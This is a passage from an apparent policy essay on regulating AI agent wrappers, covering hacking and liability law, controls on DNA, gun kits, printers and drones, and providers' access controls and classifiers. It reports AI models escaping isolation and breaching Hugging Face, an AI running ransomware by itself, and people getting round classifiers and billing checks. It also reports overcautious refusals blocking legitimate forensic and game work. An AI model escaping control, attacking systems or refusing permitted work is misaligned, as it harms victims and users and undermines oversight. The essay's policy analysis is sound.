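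A user who hacks with a wrapper can be charged with the ordinary hacking offences, even if someone else wrote the wrapper. Happe and colleagues cite JadePuffer, documented in July 2026, as the first ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. A person who set an agent that task would still be responsible for the attack. But a user whose agent breaks into a stranger's computer while pursuing a harmless goal has probably not committed the offence in section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised, and recklessness is not enough.

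The main difficulty with punishing users is catching them, as with the unidentified intruders in Thailand and Taiwan. Maintainers who publish under their own names are much easier to find but much less likely to have intended a crime.

### What negligence and product liability could add

A civil claim can cover carelessness because it does not require criminal intent. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. Courts are reluctant to hold someone responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime, so the victim of an attack would struggle to win a case against the wrapper's author, even if the author could have foreseen the attack.

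Negligence fits accidents better. If an agent deletes a user's files, a court could ask whether the agent's author left out an easy and well-known precaution, such as turning the sandbox on by default. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but a disclaimer can't bind a third party who never accepted the licence. Happe and colleagues argue that a penetration-testing agent should need a person's explicit authorisation before it copies data out of a network. Courts could adopt a precaution like that as a standard of care. Happe and colleagues also discuss a duty to withhold any tool that helps attackers significantly more than defenders, but courts would find that duty harder to enforce because nobody can reliably measure the difference.

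Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could clarify how existing civil law applies to downstream developers instead of passing new rules for them. They think this would avoid regulating too many people but might not reduce the risk enough. Many wrapper authors are volunteers without insurance, so a victim would gain little by suing them.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm caused by defects in their products, without requiring proof of carelessness. It treats software as a product, including software used through the cloud, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away a wrapper is not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the same code into a paid product is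 liable for its defects. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software, and can also be commercial if the supplier collects personal data in return for it. Hermes might be a borderline case, because a company develops it and gives it away.

This exclusion puts the cost on businesses, which can buy insurance and raise their prices, and it avoids driving volunteers away. But it also leaves developers of free wrappers under no pressure from the directive to choose safer defaults. The directive would do little about attacks anyway. Only individuals can claim, so a government ministry could not use it to recover the cost of an intrusion. Individuals can claim only for injury, damage to property or loss of data that isn't used for work.

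### Whether vague offences deter defenders

Security researchers have long objected that offences like these discourage defenders more than attackers. In the German case the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, told the court that a program's purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses it. It added that the law made defensive work harder, while criminals could still download tools from abroad. Uncertainty about the law also affected the government. According to Feil Rechtsanwälte's *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), the magazine TecChannel filed a criminal complaint in September 2007 against Germany's IT security agency because it had promoted John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. In Britain, Rapid7's *Reforming the UK's Computer Misuse Act* (2021) argues that the Act endangers dual-use open-source security tools. Rapid7 has a direct interest because it owns Metasploit,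 one such tool.

Defenders of the offences can reply that the mental element already protects honest researchers. The German court's reading supports them, and so does the apparent lack of prosecutions of people who only published a tool. But court statistics don't show how many researchers the laws deter, because they leave out those who decide not to publish. German researchers also waited almost two years for the court's reading, and British researchers still depend on guidance that prosecutors can change.

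The British government has accepted part of the objection. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws, as Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reported. In May 2026 the government said it would make the change through a new National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. A defence for reporting flaws might also not protect someone who publishes a tool.

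AI laws could add to the uncertainty. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the security policy group Disclose.io, found that none of ten American state bills on advanced AI protects researchers who use AI to look for flaws. Michigan's bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". The bills regulate developers rather than researchers, but a developer with that duty may make its models refuse legitimate security work too.

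Parliament could reduce the problem in Britain by adopting the convention's wording. Supplying a tool in the belief that it is likely to be misused would then be a crime only if the tool was designed primarily for hacking. This would make it harder to prosecute someone who knowingly sells a general tool to criminals, because prosecutors would have to prove that the seller intended the crime.

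## Controls on materials, parts and devices

The police can charge an anonymous attacker only if they find them, and nobody can recall a program that thousands of people have copied. Governments have faced the same problem with weapons and biology, and have sometimes left the knowledge alone and controlled something scarce that people need to use it. Suppliers of that input have to check their buyers, mark what they sell or keep records. These rules apply to a limited number of businesses with known addresses, instead of everyone who has a copy of a file. How well they work depends largely on whether people can get the input some other way.

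### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories rarely make long stretches of DNA themselves. They send a sequence to a supplier, which builds and ships the molecule. A supplier that screens orders compares the sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. It can then refuse or report a suspicious order.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (Institute for Progress, 2026) explains why biosecurity specialists chose to control synthetic DNA. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, so they have an interest in the answer. With research partners, they assessed more than 200 other points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and people can't easily make gene-length DNA at home. Unlike an order for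 pipettes, a DNA order also gives the supplier evidence of what the customer intends.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of leading suppliers, has screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites expert estimates that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures could be right, because large suppliers fill most of the orders and are probably more likely to screen. The second figure is more worrying because an attacker can choose the supplier.

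The main argument for compulsory screening is that suppliers that skip it save money while the public bears the risk. Many of the companies that already screen support a requirement.

The US government has moved slowly towards requiring nucleic acid screening. It issued voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 it issued a framework that told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace that framework. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

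The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's requirements. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. They must also check each customer's identity, report any order that the software flags, and keep their records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own lab, must not run any job that verified software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

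The US policy on synthetic DNA does not cover privately funded labs, companies or individuals. Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science* magazine's coverage, welcomed the policy but listed other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about short fragments and about orders split among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, because it only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

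A California law signed on 30 September 2026 goes further in one respect, because it applies to any supplier that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the state, whoever the customer is. Penalties run up to $5,000 a day (CalMatters' *AB 1864*, 2026). But the law requires suppliers to follow the 2024 federal framework, which the federal government replaced five weeks after the signing. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) rules out later versions unless the legislature adopts them. The 2024 framework also let suppliers vouch for their own screening, and the Institute for Progress reports that independent tests later found some suppliers screening badly.

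Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole US market. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *European biotech act* (2026) still listed it as in progress in April. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* says the proposal would impose screening and reporting duties that also cover benchtop machines. Britain has guidance for suppliers and users, and New Zealand has introduced a bill.

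### Whether partial screening helps

Nobody has counted the attacks that screening DNA orders has prevented, and there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. The available evidence comes from tests in which researchers posed as customers and obtained sequences that suppliers should have refused. Critics disputed the methods of the best-known test, from 2025, and several others remain unpublished for security reasons.

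Sentinel Bio and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled how the benefit of screening changes as more suppliers adopt it. They found that going from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing, but that the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60%. They recommend a target of 80%.

A simpler calculation shows why the benefit grows in this way. Suppose an attacker picks suppliers at random and keeps trying. Let *x* be the chance that a supplier refuses the order, and *q* the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, because the police step in or the attacker gives up. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

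(1 − *x*) / (1 − *x*(1 − *q*))

If suppliers that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders and half of all refusals end the attempt, the attacker succeeds 95% of the time when 10% of suppliers screen, 90% when 20% do, and 44% when 80% do. If refusals never end the attempt, the attacker eventually succeeds unless every supplier screens and catches every dangerous order. Reporting and record-keeping therefore matter as much as refusing the order.

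Attackers must also be unable to tell which suppliers screen. The Institute for Progress compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars did. For the same reason, the institute opposes publishing lists of suppliers that screen. This position is hard to reconcile with the rules now in force, because federally funded researchers need to know which suppliers qualify, and California makes suppliers post their declarations online. A rule that covered every supplier would largely remove the problem.

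The cost to most customers is small. Free software is available for checking sequences. Checking a customer costs about $14 when done by a person and $1.18 with help from AI, according to a study the institute cites, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. The burden may be heavier for the amateur biologists behind the DIYbio codes, because suppliers often judge customers by their publications and employer, and someone working at home may have neither to show.

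### Serial numbers for gun kits

Until 2022, an American could buy, without a background check, a kit with nearly everything needed to make a pistol. Federal law regulates the frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Kit makers left this part slightly unfinished and argued that it was not yet a firearm. The buyer finished it at home by drilling a few holes, and the resulting "ghost gun" had no serial number for the police to trace.

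Since August 2022, a rule from the US firearms agency, the ATF, has treated a kit or unfinished frame as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun. Sellers need a licence and must add a serial number, keep records and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Gorsuch's main example of a covered kit was "Buy Build Shoot", which a person could assemble in about 21 minutes. The Court rejected only a challenge to the rule as a whole, so sellers could still argue that it doesn't cover a particular product.

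Police recovered and sent for tracing about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to Justice Department figures in the Associated Press story *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026). The count grew by about a third in 2022, the year the rule arrived, from more than 19,000 to about 25,800, but by about 7% in 2023. Recoveries were flat or falling in several large cities, including New York and Los Angeles, according to court filings in *VanDerStok*.

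This is weak evidence that the rule worked. Police often recover guns that are years old, and have become better at recognising and reporting ghost guns. Several cities had also sued Polymer80, the company behind "Buy Build Shoot", and it closed in 2024. Lawsuits and state bans may account for some of the slowdown.

Some people have meanwhile switched to printing the frame. Everytown, a gun control campaign group, collected figures from 20 American cities showing that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose from just over 30 in 2020 to more than 325 in 2024. These numbers are small compared with the national total for ghost guns, and police may have missed more of the printed guns in the earlier years. But the kit rule can't prevent this substitution, since someone who prints a frame doesn't buy one.

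Federal law still lets hobbyists build their own guns. Those who use a kit now buy it from a licensed dealer and undergo a background check, as they would for a finished gun. Federal law does not require a serial number on a gun that a hobbyist makes from raw material, though some states do.

### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

Several states have tried to restrict the files for 3D-printed guns, and two have now passed laws on the printers themselves. Lieb describes a New York law, the first of its kind, that could require 3D printers to come with technology that blocks them from making guns. A similar bill became law in California on 26 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026).

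California's 3D printer law will take years to affect anyone. ASTM, an organisation that writes technical standards, has to act first. The state's Department of Justice then has two years to adopt performance standards, and manufacturers get further time to comply, according to *Leading the Way* by Moms Demand Action, which backed the bill. The law covers only future sales of consumer printers. Udinmwen's *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026) confirms that existing machines are exempt.

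An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have banned sales of printers without the blocking technology from March 2029, according to 3D Printing Industry's *California bill targeting 3D printed firearms passes Assembly*. GovBuddy's summary, *AB 2047* (2026), also mentions a new crime of disabling the technology. According to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026), the final text adds only to the state's Civil Code, so the crime was probably removed.

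It is doubtful whether the technology can work. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, reports that 3D-printing professionals consider it impossible to build. The NRA opposes most gun laws, but people in the printing trade have made the same objection. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, notes that gun parts often have the same shape as harmless objects, and that a model of a hand drill looks somewhat like a weapon. If the software allowed the drill, a gun designer could disguise a part as one, but blocking it would prevent people with no interest in guns from printing ordinary things.

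A DNA sequence is much easier to interpret than the shape of a 3D-printed part. Screening software can compare an order with known dangerous sequences, and the sequence largely determines what the molecule does. A plastic block with holes in it could belong to a pistol or a power tool, and the printer has no information about what else the owner plans to attach.

Printers are also easy to modify. Many hobby models run open-source firmware, the software built into the machine, which an owner can replace in a few minutes. Blocking would therefore be effective only if the firmware were locked or an outside service had to approve each job. These restrictions would mostly affect hobbyists who build and repair their own printers. Lieb quotes an industry estimate that the number of printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million, and those already sold can still print whatever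 their owners like.

### Identifying drones

American hobbyists flew model aircraft for decades with little federal supervision, and a 2012 law barred the Federal Aviation Administration from making new rules for them. By then cheap autopilots had begun to let beginners fly drones far out of sight, and Congress repealed the exemption in October 2018. Recreational pilots must now pass a short safety test, stay below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace and register any drone over 250 grams.

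The repeal also let the FAA require Remote ID, which works like a number plate. A drone that needs registration must broadcast its identity, position and speed, along with the location of its controller or take-off point. Pilots had to comply from September 2023, and the FAA began full enforcement in March 2024. Someone with a home-built drone can attach a separate transmitter, or fly without one inside an approved area such as a model-aircraft club's field.

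The drone retailer RaceDayQuads argued that constant broadcasting amounted to a warrantless search, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2022. Hobbyists also objected to paying for transmitters, which could cost $100 or more when the rule took effect. The developers of ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, reduced that cost a little by writing free software for the transmitters.

Remote ID helps the police find careless pilots, but someone planning a crime can leave the transmitter off, and a home-built drone will fly just as well without it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2024 that the FAA had given police little help in using the system. There is no good measure of whether Remote ID has reduced dangerous flights.

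For over a decade, DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the drones Americans fly, used software to stop its drones from entering sensitive areas, such as the airspace around major airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlocking code. In January 2025 it replaced those limits in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, saying that the FAA held operators responsible for where they flew. The limits had covered most hobby drones because DJI dominated the market, but no American law required them, so the company could remove them with a software update.

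DJI's limits never applied to people who built drones from separate parts. Many sellers offer motors, batteries and circuit boards, and ArduPilot software lets an aircraft built from them follow a planned route by itself. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at military airfields. 404 Media reported that the drones ran ArduPilot. The project's code of conduct asks its developers not to knowingly support weaponisation, but they cannot stop someone who has downloaded the program from using it in a weapon.

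The strike shows how capable free software for hobbyists had become when people combined it with ordinary parts. It doesn't show that ArduPilot gave Ukraine something it couldn't have had otherwise, because a state at war could have found another autopilot.

### Conditions for controlling a scarce input

A control of this kind works best when few suppliers sell the input, buyers can't easily replace it, the check places little burden on most buyers, and the rule reaches suppliers abroad, but no case meets all four conditions.

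| | Gene-length DNA | Gun kits | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | About 200 worldwide | A limited number of kit sellers | One dominant maker, but many sellers of parts |
| Hard to replace | Yes, for now | No, people can print or machine a frame | No, people can build their own |
| Light check for most buyers | Yes, though harder for amateurs | Moderate, the same as for buying a gun | Yes, apart from the cost of a transmitter |
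| Reach abroad | Partial, through research grants | Little | Little |

Whether buyers can find substitutes seems to matter most. Regulators could easily find both kit sellers and DJI, but determined buyers had other options. Gene-length DNA may also lose its advantage for regulators as benchtop machines become able to make longer sequences. The Institute for Progress reports that short fragments have up to five times as many manufacturers as gene-length DNA, which makes them harder to control.

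A country can sometimes extend its rules abroad by controlling who may sell to its market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the US market may spread screening more effectively than diplomacy. The institute spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. This approach depends on foreign suppliers wanting American customers. The institute estimates that a third of suppliers of gene-length sequences are in China, and those that sell mainly at home have less reason to comply.

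The new DNA policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and California's printer law exempts printers people already own. Retrofitting thousands of machines is much harder than building in a check before they are sold, so if a regulator waits for proof of harm, the control may cover few of the machines in use.

### The inputs of an agent wrapper

A wrapper needs a model, a computer to run on and, for most serious attacks, accounts or passwords that let the agent into other systems. Access to the best hosted models is the closest equivalent to gene-length DNA. A few companies sell it, most customers already have accounts that the companies can check, and customers' requests give some evidence of what they are doing. But open-weight models are less than a year behind, so someone refused by a host can often use a slightly weaker model. Many of the best open-weight models also come from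 China, beyond the reach of American or European rules. Checks on model access could therefore delay the misuse of new abilities, probably by months rather than years.

Computing power is a poorer candidate for control. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount, but small models run on home computers, and people can rent enough hardware by the hour to run a large one. A cloud company could check its biggest customers, but a rental order, like an order for pipettes, reveals little about the customer's purpose. Accounts and credentials are even easier to replace, since many companies issue them and attackers steal them. The intruders in Taiwan got theirs during the attack. Stronger login checks are still worth having, because they protect the target whichever model or wrapper the attacker uses.

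## Control through access to the model

Checks on customers and their requests work only for hosted models. These checks can cover even wrappers written after the model's release, because any wrapper that uses a hosted model has to send its text to the provider's servers.

A provider's terms of use can cover a wide range of users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to people who use Anthropic's own apps, developers who call its API, customers who get Claude through a cloud company, and the users of any product built on Claude. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow down or limit their access, or close the account without needing proof.

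### What a provider can and can't see

A wrapper resends its record with each call, so the provider receives the standing instructions, the list of tools, the model's earlier commands and their output, even if it has never seen the wrapper before. If an agent is surveying a company's network, this text usually includes the results.

The provider can't see the wrapper's code or the user's computer. It doesn't know whether a sandbox is on, whether a person approves each command, or whether a network's owner has agreed to a test. That agreement may be the only difference between a penetration test and a crime. An agent's work can also reach the provider as separate API requests that the provider can't reliably connect, and a wrapper that uses several companies' models sends each company only part of the job. When a business builds a product on the API, the provider may know the business but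 not the person giving the instructions.

In June 2026 Anthropic began storing all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' services. It wants to use these records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find harmless requests that it blocked by mistake. It promises not to train models on the records and to log every time an employee looks at them. Customers with confidential data may still dislike this, and some could move to open-weight models.

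Providers also publish reports on the abuse they find. Happe and colleagues reviewed reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that attackers mostly used models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, debugging malware and writing phishing messages, and that novel attacks were rare. Monitoring does catch some attackers, but the reports can't show how many it misses.

### Acting on suspicion

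Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. If a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens when someone seems to be using Fable's answers to train a rival model. Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

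Many of the flagged requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets the classifiers to block requests that are probably innocent but resemble dangerous ones. As a result, someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards will usually get only more of these innocent requests through.

A mild response to flagged sessions makes sense when attacks are rare, because most flags will be false alarms. Suppose the classifiers flag 4% of sessions, and one session in 10,000 is a real attack. Out of 10,000 sessions, they would flag 400, of which at most one is an attack. Closing every flagged account would punish 399 innocent users to stop one attacker, whereas passing their requests to a weaker model would harm them much less. In January 2026, during a dispute over unofficial wrappers, Anthropic's filters automatically banned some innocent users,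 and the company had to restore their accounts.

In early tests, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the classifiers and didn't find one, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress in a short trial. Then Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and the US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

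This episode shows how little a leading provider may know about its customers. It also led to a stricter classifier, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a successor to the open-weight model Kimi K2.

A provider can also refuse a whole category of work. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reports developers' complaints that the refusals extend to games they were commissioned to work on. A blanket rule spares the provider from working out who has permission, but it also blocks developers who have it.

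### Claude subscriptions and OpenClaw

Providers can restrict a wrapper for reasons that have little to do with safety. In 2025 many people used Claude through open wrappers such as OpenCode, which identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as the company's own wrapper, Claude Code. This let users pay a flat subscription of up to $200 a month. One user quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of Claude Code use could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked the disguised wrappers, saying they caused errors it couldn't diagnose.

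On 4 April, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plan's allowance with OpenClaw. The Next Web (2026) reported that the rule would extend to all outside wrappers within weeks, and that some users' costs would rise up to 50-fold. Anthropic told customers in an email, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), that these tools "put an outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny of Anthropic said in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) that the company was managing limited capacity and putting users of its own products and API first.

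The explanation is plausible, because an agent can send thousands of requests a day while a person might send a few hundred at most. The change also favoured Anthropic's own wrapper over its competitors. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI by then, called the change a betrayal of open-source developers. Anthropic never banned OpenClaw from using Claude, and VentureBeat points out that users could continue if they paid for what they used.

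In May Anthropic announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for outside wrappers, with usage charged at API prices. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes angry replies from users and OpenAI's offer of two free months of Codex to new business customers. Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that use through third-party apps still counts towards a subscriber's ordinary limits.

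A Claude subscription doesn't seem to cover use through every wrapper. In July the personal blog Invidious Musings reproduced a warning from Pi, an open wrapper, that people who signed in with a Claude subscription would pay separately for each unit of text. Anthropic may distinguish between apps built with its development kit and wrappers that sign in directly. In October it added API credits to some plans but left the subscription rules unchanged.

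A provider can make a popular wrapper much more expensive at short notice, without asking a court or regulator. It can also cut off a company that depends on its models. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, which makes a code editor, less than a week's notice that it was withdrawing nearly all the capacity it supplied directly.

Pricing is a poor way to prevent attacks, however. It mainly affects people who keep an assistant running all day, and the campaign in Taiwan lasted about four days. Competition weakens it further. When Anthropic blocked OpenCode in January, OpenCode's creator said he would work with OpenAI so that people could use their Codex subscriptions there instead.

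### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A provider can also withhold a model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, says Anthropic decided against a general release because of the large increase in capability.

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders. *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 more organisations would join once they met Anthropic's security requirements.

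In the same announcement, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Fable 5, which came out a week later, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with the classifiers in front of it. The partners got Mythos 5 with the hacking restrictions lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with only the biology restrictions lifted. A provider can therefore unlock one ability for one group of customers, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

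The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. The programmer Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* compared the restricted release to the responsible disclosure researchers have long wanted, but criticized Anthropic for publishing its successes without saying how often the model flagged sound code. Outsiders could not properly judge the decision without that figure.

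### Whether public models could do the same

Within weeks, two companies argued that public models could already do much of what Anthropic was restricting. Both sell AI security products, so they would benefit if customers believed that the system around a model matters more than the model.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes tests his company, AISLE, ran on flaws that Anthropic had publicised. He gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the faulty code from the operating system FreeBSD, along with some context. With no tools and a single reply, all eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (short pieces of text). On a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, only one model worked out the whole problem.

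A reader then asked whether the models could recognise that the fixed FreeBSD code was safe. Fort ran six of them three times each on the fixed version. One was right every time, but three called the safe code faulty in every run. Those three models' success on the original code is therefore very weak evidence that they can detect the flaw, since they reported one whether or not it was there.

Even a moderate rate of false alarms would be a serious problem in a search of a whole program. Another model, Qwen3 32B, was wrong about the fixed code in one run out of three. If it had the same error rate everywhere and one function in 1,000 contained a serious flaw, it would report about 333 sound functions for every faulty one. Fort acknowledges the problem and sees it as a reason to build a better system for checking results.

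Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more realistic test. The company ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode and started each run with the file that contained the flaw. The model first divided the file into sections. The wrapper then gave each section to a separate agent, which could read other files to check a suspected flaw. In all three attempts, both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library. Neither fully identified the flaws in two other programs.

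The security company Semgrep gave its models less help. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports a trial in which five models, including the two that Vidoc used, received a whole file and a simple request to find the vulnerability. The OpenBSD flaw appeared in all three companies' tests:

| Test | What the models received | Result on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The faulty code and hints, with no tools | One of eight models explained it fully |
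| Vidoc | The right file, in a wrapper that examined it section by section | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Semgrep | The right file and a simple prompt | No completely correct finding in eight runs per model |

Opus 4.6 failed in Semgrep's test and succeeded every time in Vidoc's. The companies may have judged answers differently, but much of the gap is probably because the wrapper works through the file in sections. If so, withholding a model does not stop people from getting more out of the ones they already have.

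None of the three tests included deciding where to look. Vidoc spent less than $30 per file, but a large program can have 100,000 files, which could cost up to $3 million to search at that price. Vidoc's result also doesn't show that attackers could escape the providers' control, because both models it used were hosted.

Mythos Preview had also produced a working attack on FreeBSD, which neither AISLE nor Vidoc did. Fort prompted his models for ways around the main obstacle and got plausible methods, but he didn't test them. This gap matters because Mythos Preview stood out most at building attacks. It produced 181 working attacks from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, compared with two for Anthropic's previous leading model.

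The best independent assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

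Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Compared with their 2025 average, 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which other AI tools had already searched. AISLE and Vidoc were therefore largely right that people outside Glasswing could find serious flaws, but Anthropic had good reason to treat the ability to exploit them as new.

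### How long withholding a model can help

Withholding a model helps only until someone releases an equally capable one without restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that open models trail by less than a year in general ability, but the delay for hacking may be different. That delay is probably short for finding flaws, given what AISLE's small models could do, and longer for building complex attacks.

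In its June announcement, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which means December 2026 at the earliest, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards. This was a forecast about competitors in general, not a measurement of open-weight models.

Better wrappers and better small models can both shorten the delay. Happe and colleagues note that automated penetration testing needed leading hosted models until recently, but researchers have since achieved competitive results with small models that people can run themselves.

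A delay of some months can still be useful if defenders spend it fixing flaws. If a flaw is repaired and users install the repair before attackers get a capable model, the attackers can't use the model to exploit it. Anthropic says that the slowest step is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. Giving maintainers more money and staff might therefore do as much good as withholding a model for another month.

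### The cost of strict access

When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had to reconstruct the agent's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried hosted models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the company later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". About two weeks earlier, Anthropic had warned that its new classifier would interrupt harmless tasks more often.

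Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords in the log never left the company.

The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI models that had escaped isolation during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Identity checks and account bans for customers could not have prevented it, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

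Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it, though it says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could also help by lifting restrictions for known investigators, but a company would have to enrol in such a trusted-access programme before an attack. Smaller organisations may have neither a place in a programme nor the hardware to run a large model. A government that restricted open weights to make providers' controls harder to avoid could also take away the kind of model Hugging Face fell back on.

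## How current AI rules treat wrapper builders

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a capable general-purpose wrapper for free, a recruitment company uses it to sort job applications, and the model inside it comes from a large AI developer. Current AI laws put most of their duties on the model's developer, some on the recruitment company and few or none on the hobbyist. Lawmakers partly intended this, to protect open-source projects. It also happens because several laws use training compute to decide whom they cover, and building a wrapper uses none.

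### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. A system is roughly a model plus the other parts that make it usable, such as an interface. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents have no legal category of their own. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system, so both sets of rules can apply to it.

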